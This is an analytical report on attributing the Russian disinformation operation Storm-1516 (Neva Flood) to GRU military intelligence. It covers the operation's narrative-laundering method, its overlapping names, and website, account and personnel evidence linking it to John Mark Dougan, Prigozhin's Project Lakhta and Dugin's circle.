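# Attribution of the Storm-1516 (Neva Flood) network to Russian military intelligence

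## What Storm-1516 does, and what it means to attribute it to the GRU

Storm-1516 is a Russian influence operation that has spread fabricated stories about Ukraine and Western politicians since August 2023. A story typically appears as a short video in which a supposed witness accuses someone of corruption, election fraud or sexual violence. Bloomberg had counted more than 190 such stories by April 2026, according to Meduza's *Russian disinformation network Storm-1516 is flooding the West with fake stories*. DFRLab's *Uncovering the digital infrastructure behind Russian interference in Armenian elections* (2026) examined 45 campaigns against Armenia alone.

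Western governments and researchers agree that the operation is Russian. Many also attribute it to the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, and some specifically to its Unit 29155, which Western governments blame for poisonings and explosions in Europe. How well the evidence supports these claims depends partly on what people mean by attributing the operation to the GRU, and partly on how the operation works, since each step leaves different traces.

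### How an operation runs

VIGINUM (2025), the French government service that detects foreign digital interference, gives the fullest description of the method, based on 77 operations dating from August 2023 to March 2025. Its parent body, the SGDSN, published the full report in French. *Infektion's Evolution* (Linvill and Warren, 2023), by two researchers at Clemson University, had already described much of the pattern and compared it to money laundering: someone places a false story, passes it through several hands to hide its origin, and finally gets it into ordinary circulation.

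One of the best-known examples, from November 2023, was a story that associates of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had spent $75 million of Western aid on two yachts, the Lucky Me and the My Legacy.

Every operation relies on some fabricated evidence. VIGINUM estimates that in more than half of the 77 cases the operators recruited people to record a voiceover, play a whistleblower or act in a staged scene. Since at least February 2024 they have also used AI to generate voices and faces. They forge documents to accompany the videos, such as invoices, public records and newspaper pages. The Ukrainian outlet USM reported that the sale documents for the yachts were forged. Yacht brokers denied the story, and both boats were still for sale.

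In 45 of the 77 cases, including all of the first 17, the operators then posted the material from a throwaway social media account. VIGINUM dates the first appearance of the yacht story to 23 November 2023. BBC journalists traced it to a YouTube channel with a handful of subscribers and a single video, according to Mind.ua's *Russian propaganda spread the fake that Zelenskyy had bought two yachts*.

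From March 2024 the operators relied increasingly on other people's accounts, which already had an audience. VIGINUM believes they pay for this service. The person behind one X account, @AlphaFox78, admitted taking $100 to post a video of Haitians supposedly voting illegally in the United States. The money came from Simeon Boikov, a pro-Russian influencer who has lived in the Russian consulate in Sydney since 2022. In at least 18 other cases, the story appeared first on CopyCop, a network of fake news websites and associated accounts.

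An anonymous video is weak evidence, so the operators often get a foreign news site to publish a story about it that later accounts can cite. VIGINUM confirmed this laundering in at least half of the operations, mostly through outlets in Africa and the Middle East. At least seven articles carried a label such as "sponsored". One outlet, The South African, acknowledged that an intermediary had paid it about €620 to publish a story about Kenyan workers moving to Germany.

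Linvill and Warren followed this step day by day for an earlier story, in which Zelensky's wife supposedly spent $1.1 million at Cartier in New York. The video went up on YouTube on 30 September 2023. On 2 October a news site in Burkina Faso reported the story, and at least four more African sites followed within hours, all with the video as their only evidence. By 5 October more than three dozen Russian news outlets had run it, citing a Nigerian newspaper, The Nation. The Nation had listed the article among its sponsored content, which readers arriving from social media would not have noticed.

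Linvill and Warren found eleven other stories that took the same route as the yacht story, from a newly active account to African or Arabic news sites and then to a website called DC Weekly. DC Weekly posed as a Washington newspaper and filled its pages with Fox News articles that a language model had rewritten, so that visitors would think it had a working newsroom. On 24 November it ran the yacht story under a headline about Zelensky's "Luxe Life".

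The CopyCop sites and a fairly stable circle of pro-Russian influencers almost always amplify the story. Accounts belonging to Project Lakhta, the influence apparatus built by the late Yevgeny Prigozhin, often join in. VIGINUM thinks the operators activate these participants directly. It thinks the state media, foreign sympathisers and politicians who pick the story up last mostly do so opportunistically or unwittingly.

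The yacht story got that far within weeks. In WNYC Studios' *Russia's Network of Ghost Journalists*, New York Times reporter Steven Lee Myers described how it moved from YouTube to social media, then to various outlets, then to Russian state media, without anyone checking it. Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican member of Congress, shared it. JD Vance, then a senator, asked whether Americans should accept cuts to social benefits so that Zelensky's ministers could buy bigger yachts. Facta's *Storm-1516, the pro-Russian disinformation operation threatening the public debate* (2025) notes that Vance voted against an aid package for Ukraine on 6 December 2023. But he was using the rumour to explain a position, and it is hard to know whether it changed anyone's vote. The story was still circulating on Instagram in February 2024, when PolitiFact's *Did Volodymyr Zelenskyy use US aid to buy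 yachts* rated it false.

The method has since become more elaborate. For a 2026 story that tied Emmanuel Macron to the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, the operators used a real reporter's name and photograph and prepared 91 earlier fake articles under his byline, according to *How France learned to fight Russian disinformation*. The story had more than a million views before the site went down the same day.

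Attribution is difficult because most of the people in this chain need not know who the sponsor is. An actor, a Nigerian editor and an American influencer can each take a fee from a middleman. Tracing Vance's remark back leads to DC Weekly and the man who ran it, but linking him to a Russian agency requires evidence about who paid and instructed him.

### The people in between

That man is John Mark Dougan, an American who served in the Marines and worked as a sheriff's deputy in Florida. He fled to Russia in 2016 after an FBI raid and has lived there since. VIGINUM holds him responsible for registering and maintaining the CopyCop sites. The Center for Geopolitical Expertise (CGE) is a Moscow think tank that the ultranationalist philosopher Aleksandr Dugin founded in the early 2000s. Its director, Valery Korovin, is a journalist and political scientist who has worked with Dugin since at least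 1995. Euromaidan Press' *Russia's biggest disinformation machine isn't RT* (2025) recounts an October 2024 Washington Post report that the GRU had funded Dougan and directed him through Korovin.

Yury Khoroshenky, also named as Khoroshevsky, is the alleged GRU officer. His accusers say he paid for and coordinated Storm-1516's work. VIGINUM calls him only "a potential officer" of Unit 29155.

### The GRU and Unit 29155

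Of the GRU's many numbered units, Unit 29155 has the most violent reputation. The UK government's *Profile* of GRU operations holds it responsible for the explosions at a Czech ammunition depot in 2014 and the attempted murder of the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter in Salisbury in 2018. The Cipher Brief, an American national security publication, reports that the unit has also been accused of poisoning a Bulgarian arms dealer in 2015 and attempting a coup in Montenegro in 2016.

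The unit also has hackers, whom Microsoft calls Cadet Blizzard and other security companies call Ember Bear. Shortly before Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, they attacked more than 70 Ukrainian government systems with WhisperGate, a program that destroys data. The British government describes the team as young recruits under experienced handlers, and says it has a range of capabilities but is "ill-disciplined and haphazard".

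It is fair to ask why Unit 29155, a sabotage unit, would make videos about yachts. According to The Moscow Times (2019), the security analyst Mark Galeotti considered it a bit of a stretch to present the unit as an all-purpose force. Its record looked to him like that of a special forces team for assassination and sabotage.

Later evidence weakens that objection. The Insider's *Hidden Bear*, an investigation by a Russian exile outlet that drew on leaked emails, chats and server logs, describes years of disinformation work by the unit's hackers. They posed as Ukrainian nationalists to insult Poland. They fed material to a Bulgarian journalist and sent her on reporting trips to Georgia, which produced false stories about American biological laboratories. A Syrian government-linked television channel broadcast one such report, and a cluster of websites, mostly in Russia and Africa, republished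 it. In internal chats the unit treated the laboratory stories as its best information operation and used them to justify tens of millions of dollars in extra funding. (The journalist says that she is independent and works for no government.)

This makes the unit a plausible sponsor of Storm-1516, but it is much weaker evidence that the unit is the actual sponsor, because other Russian operations launder stories in similar ways. Project Lakhta had already used at least 17 of the outlets that VIGINUM found in Storm-1516's chain.

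There is also some doubt about what "Unit 29155" now refers to. In February 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that the GRU had set up a Department of Special Tasks in 2023 and that it had absorbed Unit 29155, according to SOFX's *Russia forms secret spy unit for sabotage and assassinations in Europe* (2025). *Seabed War*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes a Special Activities Service that specialises in coups, insurgencies, terrorist attacks and sabotage, led by General Andrey Averyanov, a former commander of Unit 29155. The two titles are probably different translations of one name. In *Russia At War*, Kevin Riehle, an intelligence scholar at Brunel University London, questions the Journal's English name for the department and sees its activities as a continuation of more than twenty years of GRU history.

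Official statements still refer to the older unit, Unit 29155. Britain sanctioned it as a whole in 2025, and Ukrainian intelligence named Oleg Kushnir as its head in 2026. But many of its members had followed Averyanov to GRU headquarters by early 2024, so a payment from 2022 and an order from 2026 could come from the same people under different organizational names. An attribution to Unit 29155 in 2026 might therefore refer to the numbered unit under its present commander, the larger service around it, or a group of officers who once served together.

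### Levels of attribution, and confidence

Attribution is a judgement about who is behind an operation, and it can be as broad as a country or as specific as a person. The French Foreign Ministry's *France strongly condemns Russian actors and their intermediaries* (2025) blames Russia for Storm-1516 and mentions people close to the Russian government, but doesn't name an agency. Western officials attributed the operation to an agency when they told Bloomberg that the GRU backs it. Ukrainian intelligence attributes it to a specific unit and a person, Khoroshenky.

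A more specific attribution is a riskier claim. Unit 29155 is part of the GRU, which is part of the Russian state, so the claim that Unit 29155 controls the network cannot be more probable than the claim that the GRU does, and that cannot be more probable than the claim that the Russian state does. Attribution to a named person does not fit so neatly into this order. An officer can be on loan to another body or make money on the side, so proof that Khoroshenky paid for something would not establish whose decision it was.

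Investigators can also easily misidentify individuals. American prosecutors indicted Amin Stigal as one of the WhisperGate hackers, but The Insider found no digital evidence that he took part and suggests that investigators may have mistaken his father's traces for his. If so, the attribution to Unit 29155 would still hold, because The Insider identifies the father as the founder of the unit's hacking team.

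Analysts also distinguish how likely a claim is to be true from how confident they are in that estimate. Confidence depends on how many independent sources there are, how reliable they are, and how much of the case is inference. Suppose one person has flipped a coin a thousand times and another has just found one in the street. Both may put the chance of heads at a half, but a run of ten heads should change the finder's estimate much more. Similarly, "probably the GRU, with low confidence" is a coherent judgement. It means that the evidence points to the GRU but there is little of it, and a single forged document might reverse the conclusion.

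VIGINUM expresses both confidence and probability. It has "high confidence" that CopyCop's operators registered a copy of the website of Macron's coalition in June 2024, and considers it probable that the operators bought some of their throwaway accounts from a supplier. In 2025, however, it could not confirm that Khoroshenky or Unit 29155 was directly involved in running Storm-1516. This reflects the limits of VIGINUM's own evidence and does not mean that it denied their involvement or thought it unlikely.

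### Four kinds of link

Even a firm attribution to the GRU leaves open what the GRU does. Four relationships are worth keeping apart.

Funding means paying for the work. If a GRU officer pays the rent on a server, the GRU has funded the operation, whatever the server's users publish. Tasking means ordering a particular job, such as a video about a German candidate before polling day. The Insider's account of the Bulgarian journalist's trips to Georgia describes tasking.

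Coordination means sharing plans and results, with or without orders. The research newsletter gnidaproject, in *Recent Social Design Agency leak points to Storm-1516 coordination*, interprets leaked correspondence as showing at least this level of contact between Storm-1516 and an official in Russia's Presidential Administration. That office is separate from the GRU, so an operation can coordinate with one part of the state while another part funds it.

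Control means having the power to veto a story, stop a campaign or replace the people running it. The Insider reports that in 2019 Unit 29155's hackers helped publish leaked documents that embarrassed Serbia, a country friendly to Russia. According to the unit's own emails, Vladimir Putin intervened personally, and the unit was reprimanded and told to run no more uncoordinated operations. The state was already funding the hackers, but this intervention showed that it also controlled them.

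A sponsor can have any of these links without the others. Boikov funded and tasked @AlphaFox78 when he paid the account about ten times and chose what it would post for the money, but nothing suggests that he had a say in the rest of its output. An intelligence service could also control an operation that a businessman or a foundation pays for.

Published descriptions of Storm-1516 often blur these differences. Western officials say that the GRU "backs" it, which could be true even if the GRU only paid for it. *How France learned to fight Russian disinformation* reports that by 2026 VIGINUM was describing it as run by the GRU, which implies control. In September 2026, DFRLab called it an operation "publicly attributed" to Russian military intelligence, which does not specify the link. Funding is usually the easiest of the four to document, because payments leave bank records and invoices.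 Control is harder, because it shows mainly when a sponsor and its operators disagree, and outsiders rarely see those disagreements.

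## The names given to the operation

Researchers and officials have published evidence about this operation under at least five names, three of which cover only its websites. A reader who treats the names as synonyms can easily take proof that someone paid for a website as proof that they paid for the whole operation.

### Discovery and first name

The operation had no name when researchers found it. Linvill and Warren, who direct Clemson's Media Forensics Hub, spent months on the Cartier story, according to Clemson University's *Clemson Media Forensics Hub digs into Russian ‘narrative laundering’*. When they published their findings on 15 December 2023, they called the operation a Russia-linked "narrative laundering campaign". Their list of twelve linked stories began on 31 August that year with a claim that Prince Andrew had abducted children in Ukraine.

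All twelve stories had appeared on DC Weekly, so the operation and the website came to public notice together, but the two were distinct. DC Weekly had been running in its current form since April 2021, more than two years before the first story on the list. By mid-November 2023 it had published over 40,000 articles, almost all taken from other outlets. It also ran translated pieces from Kremlin-aligned media that involved no fake witnesses.

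The name Storm-1516 dates from the following spring. Microsoft's *Nation-states engage in US-focused influence operations ahead of US presidential election* (2024), published on 17 April, used it for an actor that shared the method Clemson had described and some of the same websites, including DC Weekly. Microsoft described this actor as affiliated with Russia and did not mention the GRU. If anything, its general remarks suggested a source other than the GRU, since it thought that the Presidential Administration backed or had ties to the most prolific Russian influence actors and that Russia was relying less on its intelligence services than in 2016. It did not say whether this applied to Storm-1516.

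DFRLab's *Storm-1516 operation targets the Baltic states* (2026) says the operation began in August 2024 and got its name that September, but both dates are too late. DFRLab cites a Clemson report for the start date, *Writers of the Storm* by Warren, Linvill and colleagues (2024), which puts the start at August 2023 or earlier. The 2024 start date is probably a slip, since DFRLab also writes that Clemson had been monitoring the operation since the end of 2023.

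For the second date, DFRLab cites Microsoft's *Russia leverages cyber proxies and Volga Flood assets in expansive influence efforts* (2024), dated 17 September. Microsoft already treated Storm-1516 as familiar in that report and referred readers to an earlier one for its "tried-and-true method". VIGINUM agrees with Clemson about when the operation began. Its first case, from August 2023, is a story by a fake journalist that Zelensky's mother-in-law had bought a $5 million property in an Egyptian resort. The operation was therefore active by August 2023 and had its name by April 2024.

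### What Microsoft's names mean

Microsoft renamed Storm-1516 Neva Flood in March 2025, according to VIGINUM.

Microsoft names the groups it tracks after weather. "Storm" with a four-digit number is a temporary label for a group that is new or poorly understood. Once Microsoft has high confidence about the group's origin or identity, it gives the group a permanent two-word name or merges it into a group that already has one.

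The second word of a permanent name gives the group's family, and the first word only tells members of that family apart. For hackers who work for a state, the family indicates the country: Typhoon for China, Sandstorm for Iran, Blizzard for Russia. For everyone else, it indicates a type of activity or a motive. Tempest groups are after money, Tsunami groups sell cyberweapons, and Flood groups run influence operations.

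"Flood" therefore doesn't even identify a country. Taizi Flood is Chinese and Sefid Flood is Iranian. (Microsoft seems to take the first word from a river in the country concerned. The Neva runs through St Petersburg, where Prigozhin had his troll factory, but nothing in the rules suggests that this is a clue.)

Microsoft's published table has a separate column for the country. In April 2026 it listed Neva Flood as "Russia, Influence operations", with no agency. An older version of the table had the same entry for Storm-1516, so the renaming didn't change the published attribution. Microsoft may have privately learned more about the operators in the meantime, but under its rules, high confidence that a group is Russian is enough for a permanent name.

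The name is not evidence against attributing the operation to the GRU either. An influence operation can belong to the Flood family regardless of who sponsors it. Microsoft has reported that the Presidential Administration backs Ruza Flood, another member of the family, but the name doesn't indicate this.

A name in Microsoft's system cannot show that a group belongs to the GRU specifically. Even "Blizzard" would not have done so, because Microsoft uses it both for Cadet Blizzard, the hackers of the GRU's Unit 29155, and for Star Blizzard, which it links to the FSB, Russia's domestic security service. Citing Microsoft for an attribution to the GRU requires a statement by Microsoft about the sponsor, and the table contains none.

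The new name, Neva Flood, has not caught on. Bloomberg's April 2026 investigation used Storm-1516, as The Ukrainian Week's *Storm-1516 and rise of Russia’s disinformation networks* (2026) recounts. A 2026 report on the Hungarian election from Clemson's Media Forensics Hub also used that name. Microsoft's own table still has separate rows for Storm-1516 and Neva Flood.

### Names for the websites

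Four groups of names turn up in reporting on Storm-1516, and only the first refers to the operation as a whole.

| Names | What they cover | Relation to Storm-1516 |
|---|---|---|
| Storm-1516, Neva Flood | The whole operation, from staged videos and forged documents to laundering and amplification | The same operation |
| CopyCop, False Façade, MAGAstan | The fake news websites tied to Dougan | One of its channels, which other Russian actors also use |
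| Storm-1099, Ruza Flood, Doppelganger | Copies of real news sites, along with invented outlets | A separate operation |
| Storm-1679, Oka Flood, Matryoshka | Fake videos and fake news reports | A separate operation |

Recorded Future, an American cybersecurity company, named the websites CopyCop. The EU's diplomatic service, the European External Action Service, calls them False Façade. MAGAstan is a less common name for the same network.

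VIGINUM treats the CopyCop websites and the Storm-1516 operation as separate. It finds that CopyCop's operators take a direct part in Storm-1516, and that the two are sometimes closely intertwined. But it finds that several Russian actors now use the sites, and that most of the 77 stories it examined first appeared elsewhere.

Other sources use CopyCop and Storm-1516 as names for the same operation. Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* and *Inside the CopyCop Playbook* both describe CopyCop as "also known as Storm-1516". Microsoft lists CopyCop as another name for Neva Flood. Icard, Vuichard and colleagues analysed 2,646 French articles from the "Storm-1516/CopyCop campaign".

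Whether to use one name for the websites and the videos is partly a choice of definition. One name is reasonable if the same people run the websites and make the videos, but that needs its own evidence. A study of how a language model wrote 2,646 articles can reveal a good deal about the websites, but not who hired a student in St Petersburg to play a Cartier employee.

Merging the names also makes it easy to apply a finding about one operation to the other. In 2025 Facta said Storm-1516 had created more than 100 fake German-language websites. Recorded Future had counted 94 sites aimed at Germany and attributed them to CopyCop. By VIGINUM's definitions, CopyCop's operators built such sites, and Storm-1516 published some of its stories on them.

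The distinction between Dougan's activity and the operation matters much more when the finding is about money. Hock (2026), in *Hack Exposes Inner Workings of Russian Influence Operation “Storm-1516”*, writes that files hackers took from Dougan's devices confirm that the Center for Geopolitical Expertise financed Dougan's activity. The article's one-line summary describes this as details of the operation's funding.

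A payment to Dougan is good evidence about the man who ran the websites. To show who funded Storm-1516 as a whole, investigators would also have to connect the payer to the spending on actors, influencers and sponsored articles in African newspapers. The same applies to any payment from a GRU officer towards the websites, since several Russian groups use them.

### Two operations that people confuse with it

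Doppelganger is the older of the two. EU DisinfoLab, a Brussels research organisation, exposed it in September 2022. Its operators copied the websites of real news organisations and published false articles on the copies. Microsoft first tracked it as Storm-1099 and later renamed it Ruza Flood.

The evidence suggests that the GRU is not the operation's sponsor. Microsoft attributes much of the work to teams that almost certainly take direction from ANO Dialog, a Russian state organisation, and spread the propaganda that the Presidential Administration prefers. The Social Design Agency, a Moscow contractor for the Presidential Administration, also worked on it. Lyndell (2026), in *Putin’s “Doppelgängers”*, identifies Foreign Ministry officials and Security Council staff among the people behind its European campaign.

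In March 2024, Storm-1516 spread a fabricated story that the US State Department was running Doppelganger with the help of exiled Russian opposition figures.

Doppelganger and Storm-1516 used to be fairly easy to tell apart because Doppelganger copied real newspapers, while Storm-1516 mostly invented its newspapers and witnesses. That contrast has weakened. *A Russian disinformation campaign cloned Euromaidan Press to blame Ukraine* (Shandra, 2026) describes a fake copy of the outlet's website, which researchers tied to Storm-1516. The copy blamed Ukraine for a Russian strike on the city of Kramatorsk.

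This makes it harder to attribute operations by their methods. DFRLab examined four false stories about the Baltic states from the summer of 2026 and saw a pattern typical of campaigns attributed to the GRU, the copying of reputable outlets' websites and logos. But Doppelganger had been doing this for the Presidential Administration since 2022, so a copied website alone is no better evidence of the GRU's involvement than of the Administration's.

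Storm-1679 is easy to confuse with Storm-1516 because both make fake videos and their temporary names look similar. VIGINUM calls Storm-1679 Matryoshka, and Microsoft now calls it Oka Flood. In 2024 it targeted France and the Paris Olympics for months before turning to the American election.

Microsoft described videos that Storm-1679 and Storm-1516 spread around the beginning of September 2024. Storm-1679 posted one of a fake New York billboard about Kamala Harris, which had more than 100,000 views on X within four hours. Storm-1516 circulated one in which an actor accused Harris of paralysing a girl in a hit-and-run in 2011. A reporter who saw both videos could easily have thought one team made them.

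Microsoft nevertheless treated Storm-1516, Storm-1679 and Ruza Flood as three actors. It attributed their simultaneous turn against Harris to direction from the top of the Kremlin. If that is right, shared targets and timing are poor evidence of a shared operator, because several agencies and contractors could have received the same instruction. VIGINUM also covers Storm-1516 and Matryoshka in separate reports, and UNITED24 Media's *Inside Russia’s Matryoshka Campaign, Designed to Sway Spanish Voters Ahead of Elections* still describes Matryoshka as a separate campaign.

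### Defining an operation without its operator

VIGINUM calls Storm-1516 an "information manipulation set", which it defines as the behaviour, tools, techniques and resources that a malicious actor or group of actors uses in one or more digital influence operations. Analysts can apply the term without knowing who is behind the activity.

The definition leaves out the sponsor because analysts see the videos, accounts and web addresses first, and learn about the sponsor much later, if ever. Otherwise, VIGINUM would have had to settle who ordered the 77 operations before grouping them, and to redraw the group whenever it changed its conclusion.

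In October 2024, Warren and colleagues argued that Storm-1516 was tightly connected to the Foundation to Battle Injustice, an organisation that Prigozhin had founded. The same month, the Washington Post reported that the GRU was funding Dougan. These accounts point to different parts of the Russian system, and they may both be partly right. Researchers could compare the two accounts because they agreed well enough on which stories needed explaining.

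The definition also allows one agency to run several sets and several sponsors to share one. Platforms can act against a set's accounts before anyone has identified the sponsor. EU DisinfoLab, which ran a working group on the concept, recommends using it to disrupt operations as well as to attribute them.

Grouping the stories has a drawback, because every later attribution depends on the grouping. If investigators proved that a GRU officer had ordered one of the 77 stories, that would be evidence about the other 76 only to the extent that VIGINUM was right to put them together. The grounds for including a story vary in strength. VIGINUM found the same French-speaking man playing a reporter in three operations, twice in Paris and once in Courchevel, which strongly links those three.

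DFRLab had less evidence linking the Baltic stories to the operation. It relied largely on X accounts that it had previously connected to Storm-1516 and that had started or helped spread the stories. Some such accounts post for money and also publish plenty of their own material, so their involvement is weaker evidence than a shared actor or server would be.

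## What websites, accounts and methods reveal

Researchers found their first named suspect, Dougan, through the server that hosted DC Weekly. They have since identified many of the people and organisations around Storm-1516 through technical and behavioural studies, but these studies reveal much less about who pays for it.

### Tracing DC Weekly to Dougan

A website's domain name, such as dcweekly.org, points to the numerical address (IP address) of the computer that hosts it, and several services archive these records. Linvill and Warren looked up the IP address DC Weekly used when it relaunched in April 2021. The other sites at that address were all connected to Dougan, including his personal site (badvolf.com), a gossip site about the sheriff's office where he had worked, two sites selling his books, and the site of a security firm called Falcon Eye Tech.

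An early entry in Whois, the public register of domain owners, also listed the owner of dcweekly.org as "Mark Dugan". DC Weekly and Falcon Eye Tech used the same SSL certificate, the file that lets a site encrypt its traffic. Both sites had a first author named "Devlin", and DC Weekly credited its Cartier story to an invented reporter named Jessica Devlin.

Any one of these traces could be misleading on its own, because hosting companies often put strangers' sites on the same machine and anyone can enter a false name in a register. But a stranger is very unlikely to share Dougan's server, his certificate and an author name, so together they are strong evidence that he ran DC Weekly.

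DC Weekly also had a connection to Prigozhin's circle. Most of the 17 author profiles that Linvill and Warren checked used stolen photographs, but two showed real pro-Russian journalists, Sonja van den Ende and George Eliason, and linked to their actual contact details. Linvill and Warren suggest that the two may have appeared under their own names on an earlier version of the site and were never fully removed. Eliason's photograph was also on the website of Prigozhin's Foundation to Battle Injustice, whose head had interviewed him. DC Weekly republished the foundation's reports.

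The language model that rewrote DC Weekly's articles sometimes left parts of its instructions in the text. The instructions were to take a cynical tone about American support for Ukraine and to treat Donald Trump and the Republicans favourably. This is useful evidence of the site operator's aims, but almost any Russian sponsor could have had the same aims. Linvill and Warren concluded that the network was affiliated with Russia but did not name an agency.

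### Microsoft's judgement about the troll factory

According to VIGINUM, Microsoft judged in 2024 that Storm-1516 was an offshoot of the Internet Research Agency, Prigozhin's "troll factory", and that veterans of the agency might be running the network from St Petersburg.

It is hard to tell what Microsoft based this on, because its election reports of April, August and September 2024 do not mention it. In April, Microsoft even described Russia as relying less on the agency than in 2016. The August report, *Iran steps into US election 2024 with cyber-enabled influence operations* (2024), ranked Storm-1516 as the most impactful of three Russian actors targeting the election. But the actor it tied to Prigozhin was Rybar, a group of military bloggers associated with his media company RIA FAN until 2022. In October, Microsoft's *As the U.S. election nears, Russia, Iran and China step up influence*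 (2024) called Storm-1516 a "Kremlin-aligned troll farm", which is consistent with the earlier judgement but could also describe other organisations.

Linvill and Warren had emphasised how little the operation resembled the agency's best-known work. Between 2015 and 2017 the agency built fake social media personas with large followings. The campaign behind the Cartier story used few fake accounts, and DC Weekly had no social media presence.

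This is only weak evidence against Microsoft's judgement, because Prigozhin's organisation changed its methods after 2017. It hired amateur actors and paid African news sites to publish its stories, as Storm-1516 does. Even if Microsoft was right about the veterans, that would not identify the sponsor, because Prigozhin died in August 2023 and his former employees could have gone to work for the GRU, the Presidential Administration or a private contractor.

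### VIGINUM's study of the websites

VIGINUM published the largest technical study on 6 May 2025, the day the French Foreign Ministry condemned Storm-1516. Of the 77 operations in the study, 35 targeted Ukraine's image, and the other 42 targeted Western politicians, Western elections and the exiled Russian opposition. VIGINUM investigated the people and websites that recurred across these operations.

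CopyCop was by far the largest group of websites. By 25 March 2025, VIGINUM had linked at least 293 current and former sites to it, based on similarities in how the operators registered, configured and used the domains. Ten months earlier, NewsGuard, an American company that rates news sites, had counted 167 sites in Dougan's network (*Details of Burgeoning Network of Kremlin Propagandist*, 2024).

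The network is much older than Storm-1516. Its first domains date from March 2017, and many of the early ones served Dougan's private interests. He sold computer equipment on badvolf.com and used other sites to attack the phone maker Huawei and to take revenge on people who had investigated him. He also hosted websites for pro-Russian American commentators, including Tim Kirby and Mike Jones, who both live in Russia.

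This early network sat on a handful of IP addresses and looks like one man's private server. Two of its sites, DC Weekly and Clear Story, amplified the first Storm-1516 stories between August 2023 and March 2024. (Dougan and Jones later fell out. Jones has debunked several Storm-1516 stories, and Dougan has blamed him for some of the network's domains.)

The operators changed their methods in January 2024. They began registering dozens of domains that posed as American, British or French newspapers, at least 84 of them on 10 May 2024 alone. They increasingly used Cloudflare, a service that hides the real address of a site's server, and stopped making the mistakes that public reports had described. They put new sites on shared servers, sometimes in the country they were targeting, and gave nearly every site a different design.

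VIGINUM suggests that the GRU and Korovin's think tank, the CGE, may have helped with these improvements. It bases this on documents that the Washington Post obtained from a European intelligence service, and the technical record alone would not have led to that conclusion. A simpler explanation for at least some of the changes is that the operators were reacting to Linvill and Warren, who had publicly described Dougan's mistakes on 15 December 2023, only weeks before the operators began to hide their servers. Registering 84 domains in a day takes some money and organisation, but a private contractor could do it.

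The new precautions also made the websites harder to attribute. In January 2024 the operators registered infosindependants.fr, which was later the first to publish a false story about Paris renaming a bridge after the Red Army. The site shared an address with at least eleven others linked to Dougan, including his security firm's, which clearly connects it to him.

The evidence linking ensemble-24.fr, the June 2024 copy of the Macron coalition's website, to the network is less direct. The site used the same two IP addresses as the network's fake Berlin newspaper, and was close to the address of a fake Cyprus casino hotel website. Neighbouring addresses on a commercial host can easily belong to unrelated customers, but Microsoft and Recorded Future also linked the site to the network.

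Throwaway accounts can also connect one story to another. In September 2023 Storm-1516 used three YouTube accounts to accuse NATO soldiers of rape, Zelensky of taking part in orgies and Ukraine of recruiting Islamic State fighters. All three accounts were created on 30 September 2022, so VIGINUM thinks they came from one supplier. The shared date is good evidence that the three stories are connected, but it does not identify the buyer.

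### Ties to Project Lakhta

The best evidence of a link to Prigozhin's Project Lakhta comes from two operations in late 2023. On 20 October someone registered azov-france.fr, a site named after Ukraine's Azov battalion. Ten days later Storm-1516 released a video in which a supposed Algerian said he had joined Azov, then laundered and amplified it in the usual way. VIGINUM attributes the site to Lakhta with high confidence and thinks the video was mainly meant to draw attention to the site.

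On 18 December someone registered mytransitionua.org, supposedly a Ukrainian site supporting transgender people. Five days later Storm-1516 spread a fake post promoting it. VIGINUM also attributes this site to Lakhta with high confidence. In both cases Lakhta's social media accounts helped to spread the story.

VIGINUM concludes that the two groups must have coordinated. That seems right, because an outsider was unlikely to notice an obscure new website and produce a video or fake post about it within days. But the conclusion depends on VIGINUM having correctly attributed the two websites to Lakhta, and its report gives little of the evidence for that attribution.

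The groups have also shared social media accounts. In at least two cases, an account that VIGINUM attributes to Lakhta with high confidence was the first to post a Storm-1516 story. One of these accounts, @patriotesunis1, claimed on 23 December 2024 that French police had released a Chadian migrant accused of raping a minor. Three days later, it and another Lakhta account promoted the story in sponsored posts. VIGINUM thinks Lakhta's accounts may take part because of personal or organisational ties rather than payment.

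Many of the regular amplifiers have ties to two organisations, the Foundation to Battle Injustice and the BRICS Journalists Association, which belongs to the foundation. Mira Terada, a Russian who spent two years in an American prison for money laundering, reportedly runs both. Chay Bowes, an Irish-born journalist in Russia who used to work for the state broadcaster RT, shares almost every story within hours. The Telegram channel that most often posts the stories first, @golosmordora, used to appear on RIA FAN's list of bloggers.

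VIGINUM thinks this regularity is too great to be a coincidence and that someone probably asks these people to post. The posts do not indicate who that would be.

The 17 or more outlets that both groups used, such as NetAfrique in Burkina Faso, are weaker evidence, because an outlet that sells articles may sell them to anyone. The same doubt applies to shared techniques. Storm-1516's supporters have promoted its stories in the comment sections of at least five American and British news sites, using at least 194 fake users. Lakhta had used comment sections before, but outsiders had described the method publicly, so anyone could have copied it. VIGINUM accepts that Storm-1516 could have copied it opportunistically, but thinks the exact repetition makes it more likely that former Lakhta operators passed on their working practices.

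VIGINUM could not confirm all of Microsoft's claims about the Internet Research Agency, but it thinks that parts of Prigozhin's apparatus went to work for Storm-1516 after his death, during the reorganisation of his influence network. The timing is suggestive but doesn't fit perfectly. VIGINUM dates the first Storm-1516 operation to 20 August 2023, three days before Prigozhin died, so his death can't have prompted it, although his network had been in trouble since his failed mutiny in June.

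### Ties to Dugin's circle

The evidence on Aleksandr Dugin's circle consists mostly of shared servers, a shared office and personal acquaintance. The CGE has had its main web page on the site of Evrazia, Dugin's political party, since at least 2003. According to old domain records, Evrazia's site shared servers with other sites apparently run by Dugin, Valery Korovin and their colleagues, including personal pages and sites for party branches, Orthodox churches and anarchist groups. These servers link the CGE to Dugin but do not link either to Storm-1516.

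A separate server provides a link to Dougan. CopyCop's infrastructure hosted the website of the Fidel Castro Foundation. Korovin is active in the foundation, and its founder, Leonid Savin, edits the website geopolitika.ru. The CGE, the Castro foundation, geopolitika.ru and Dugin's International Eurasian Movement all list the same contact address, office 314 at 11/1 Bryusov Lane in central Moscow. Dougan has appeared in videos filmed there, including interviews with Kirby. Since at least 2021, he and Korovin have attended many of the same events, including one about an alleged American-Ukrainian biological weapons programme.

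This evidence makes it very likely that Dougan worked with Korovin's circle. It does not show what they worked on, and VIGINUM could not confirm that the CGE was directly involved in Storm-1516. VIGINUM also found connections between this circle and Yury Khoroshenky, the alleged GRU officer, but it was looking for him because the Washington Post had already named him.

Some of Dugin's allies abroad take part in the operation. Raphael Machado and Lucas Leiroz belong to Nova Resistência, a Brazilian nationalist organisation close to Dugin, and helped spread at least eight of the 77 stories.

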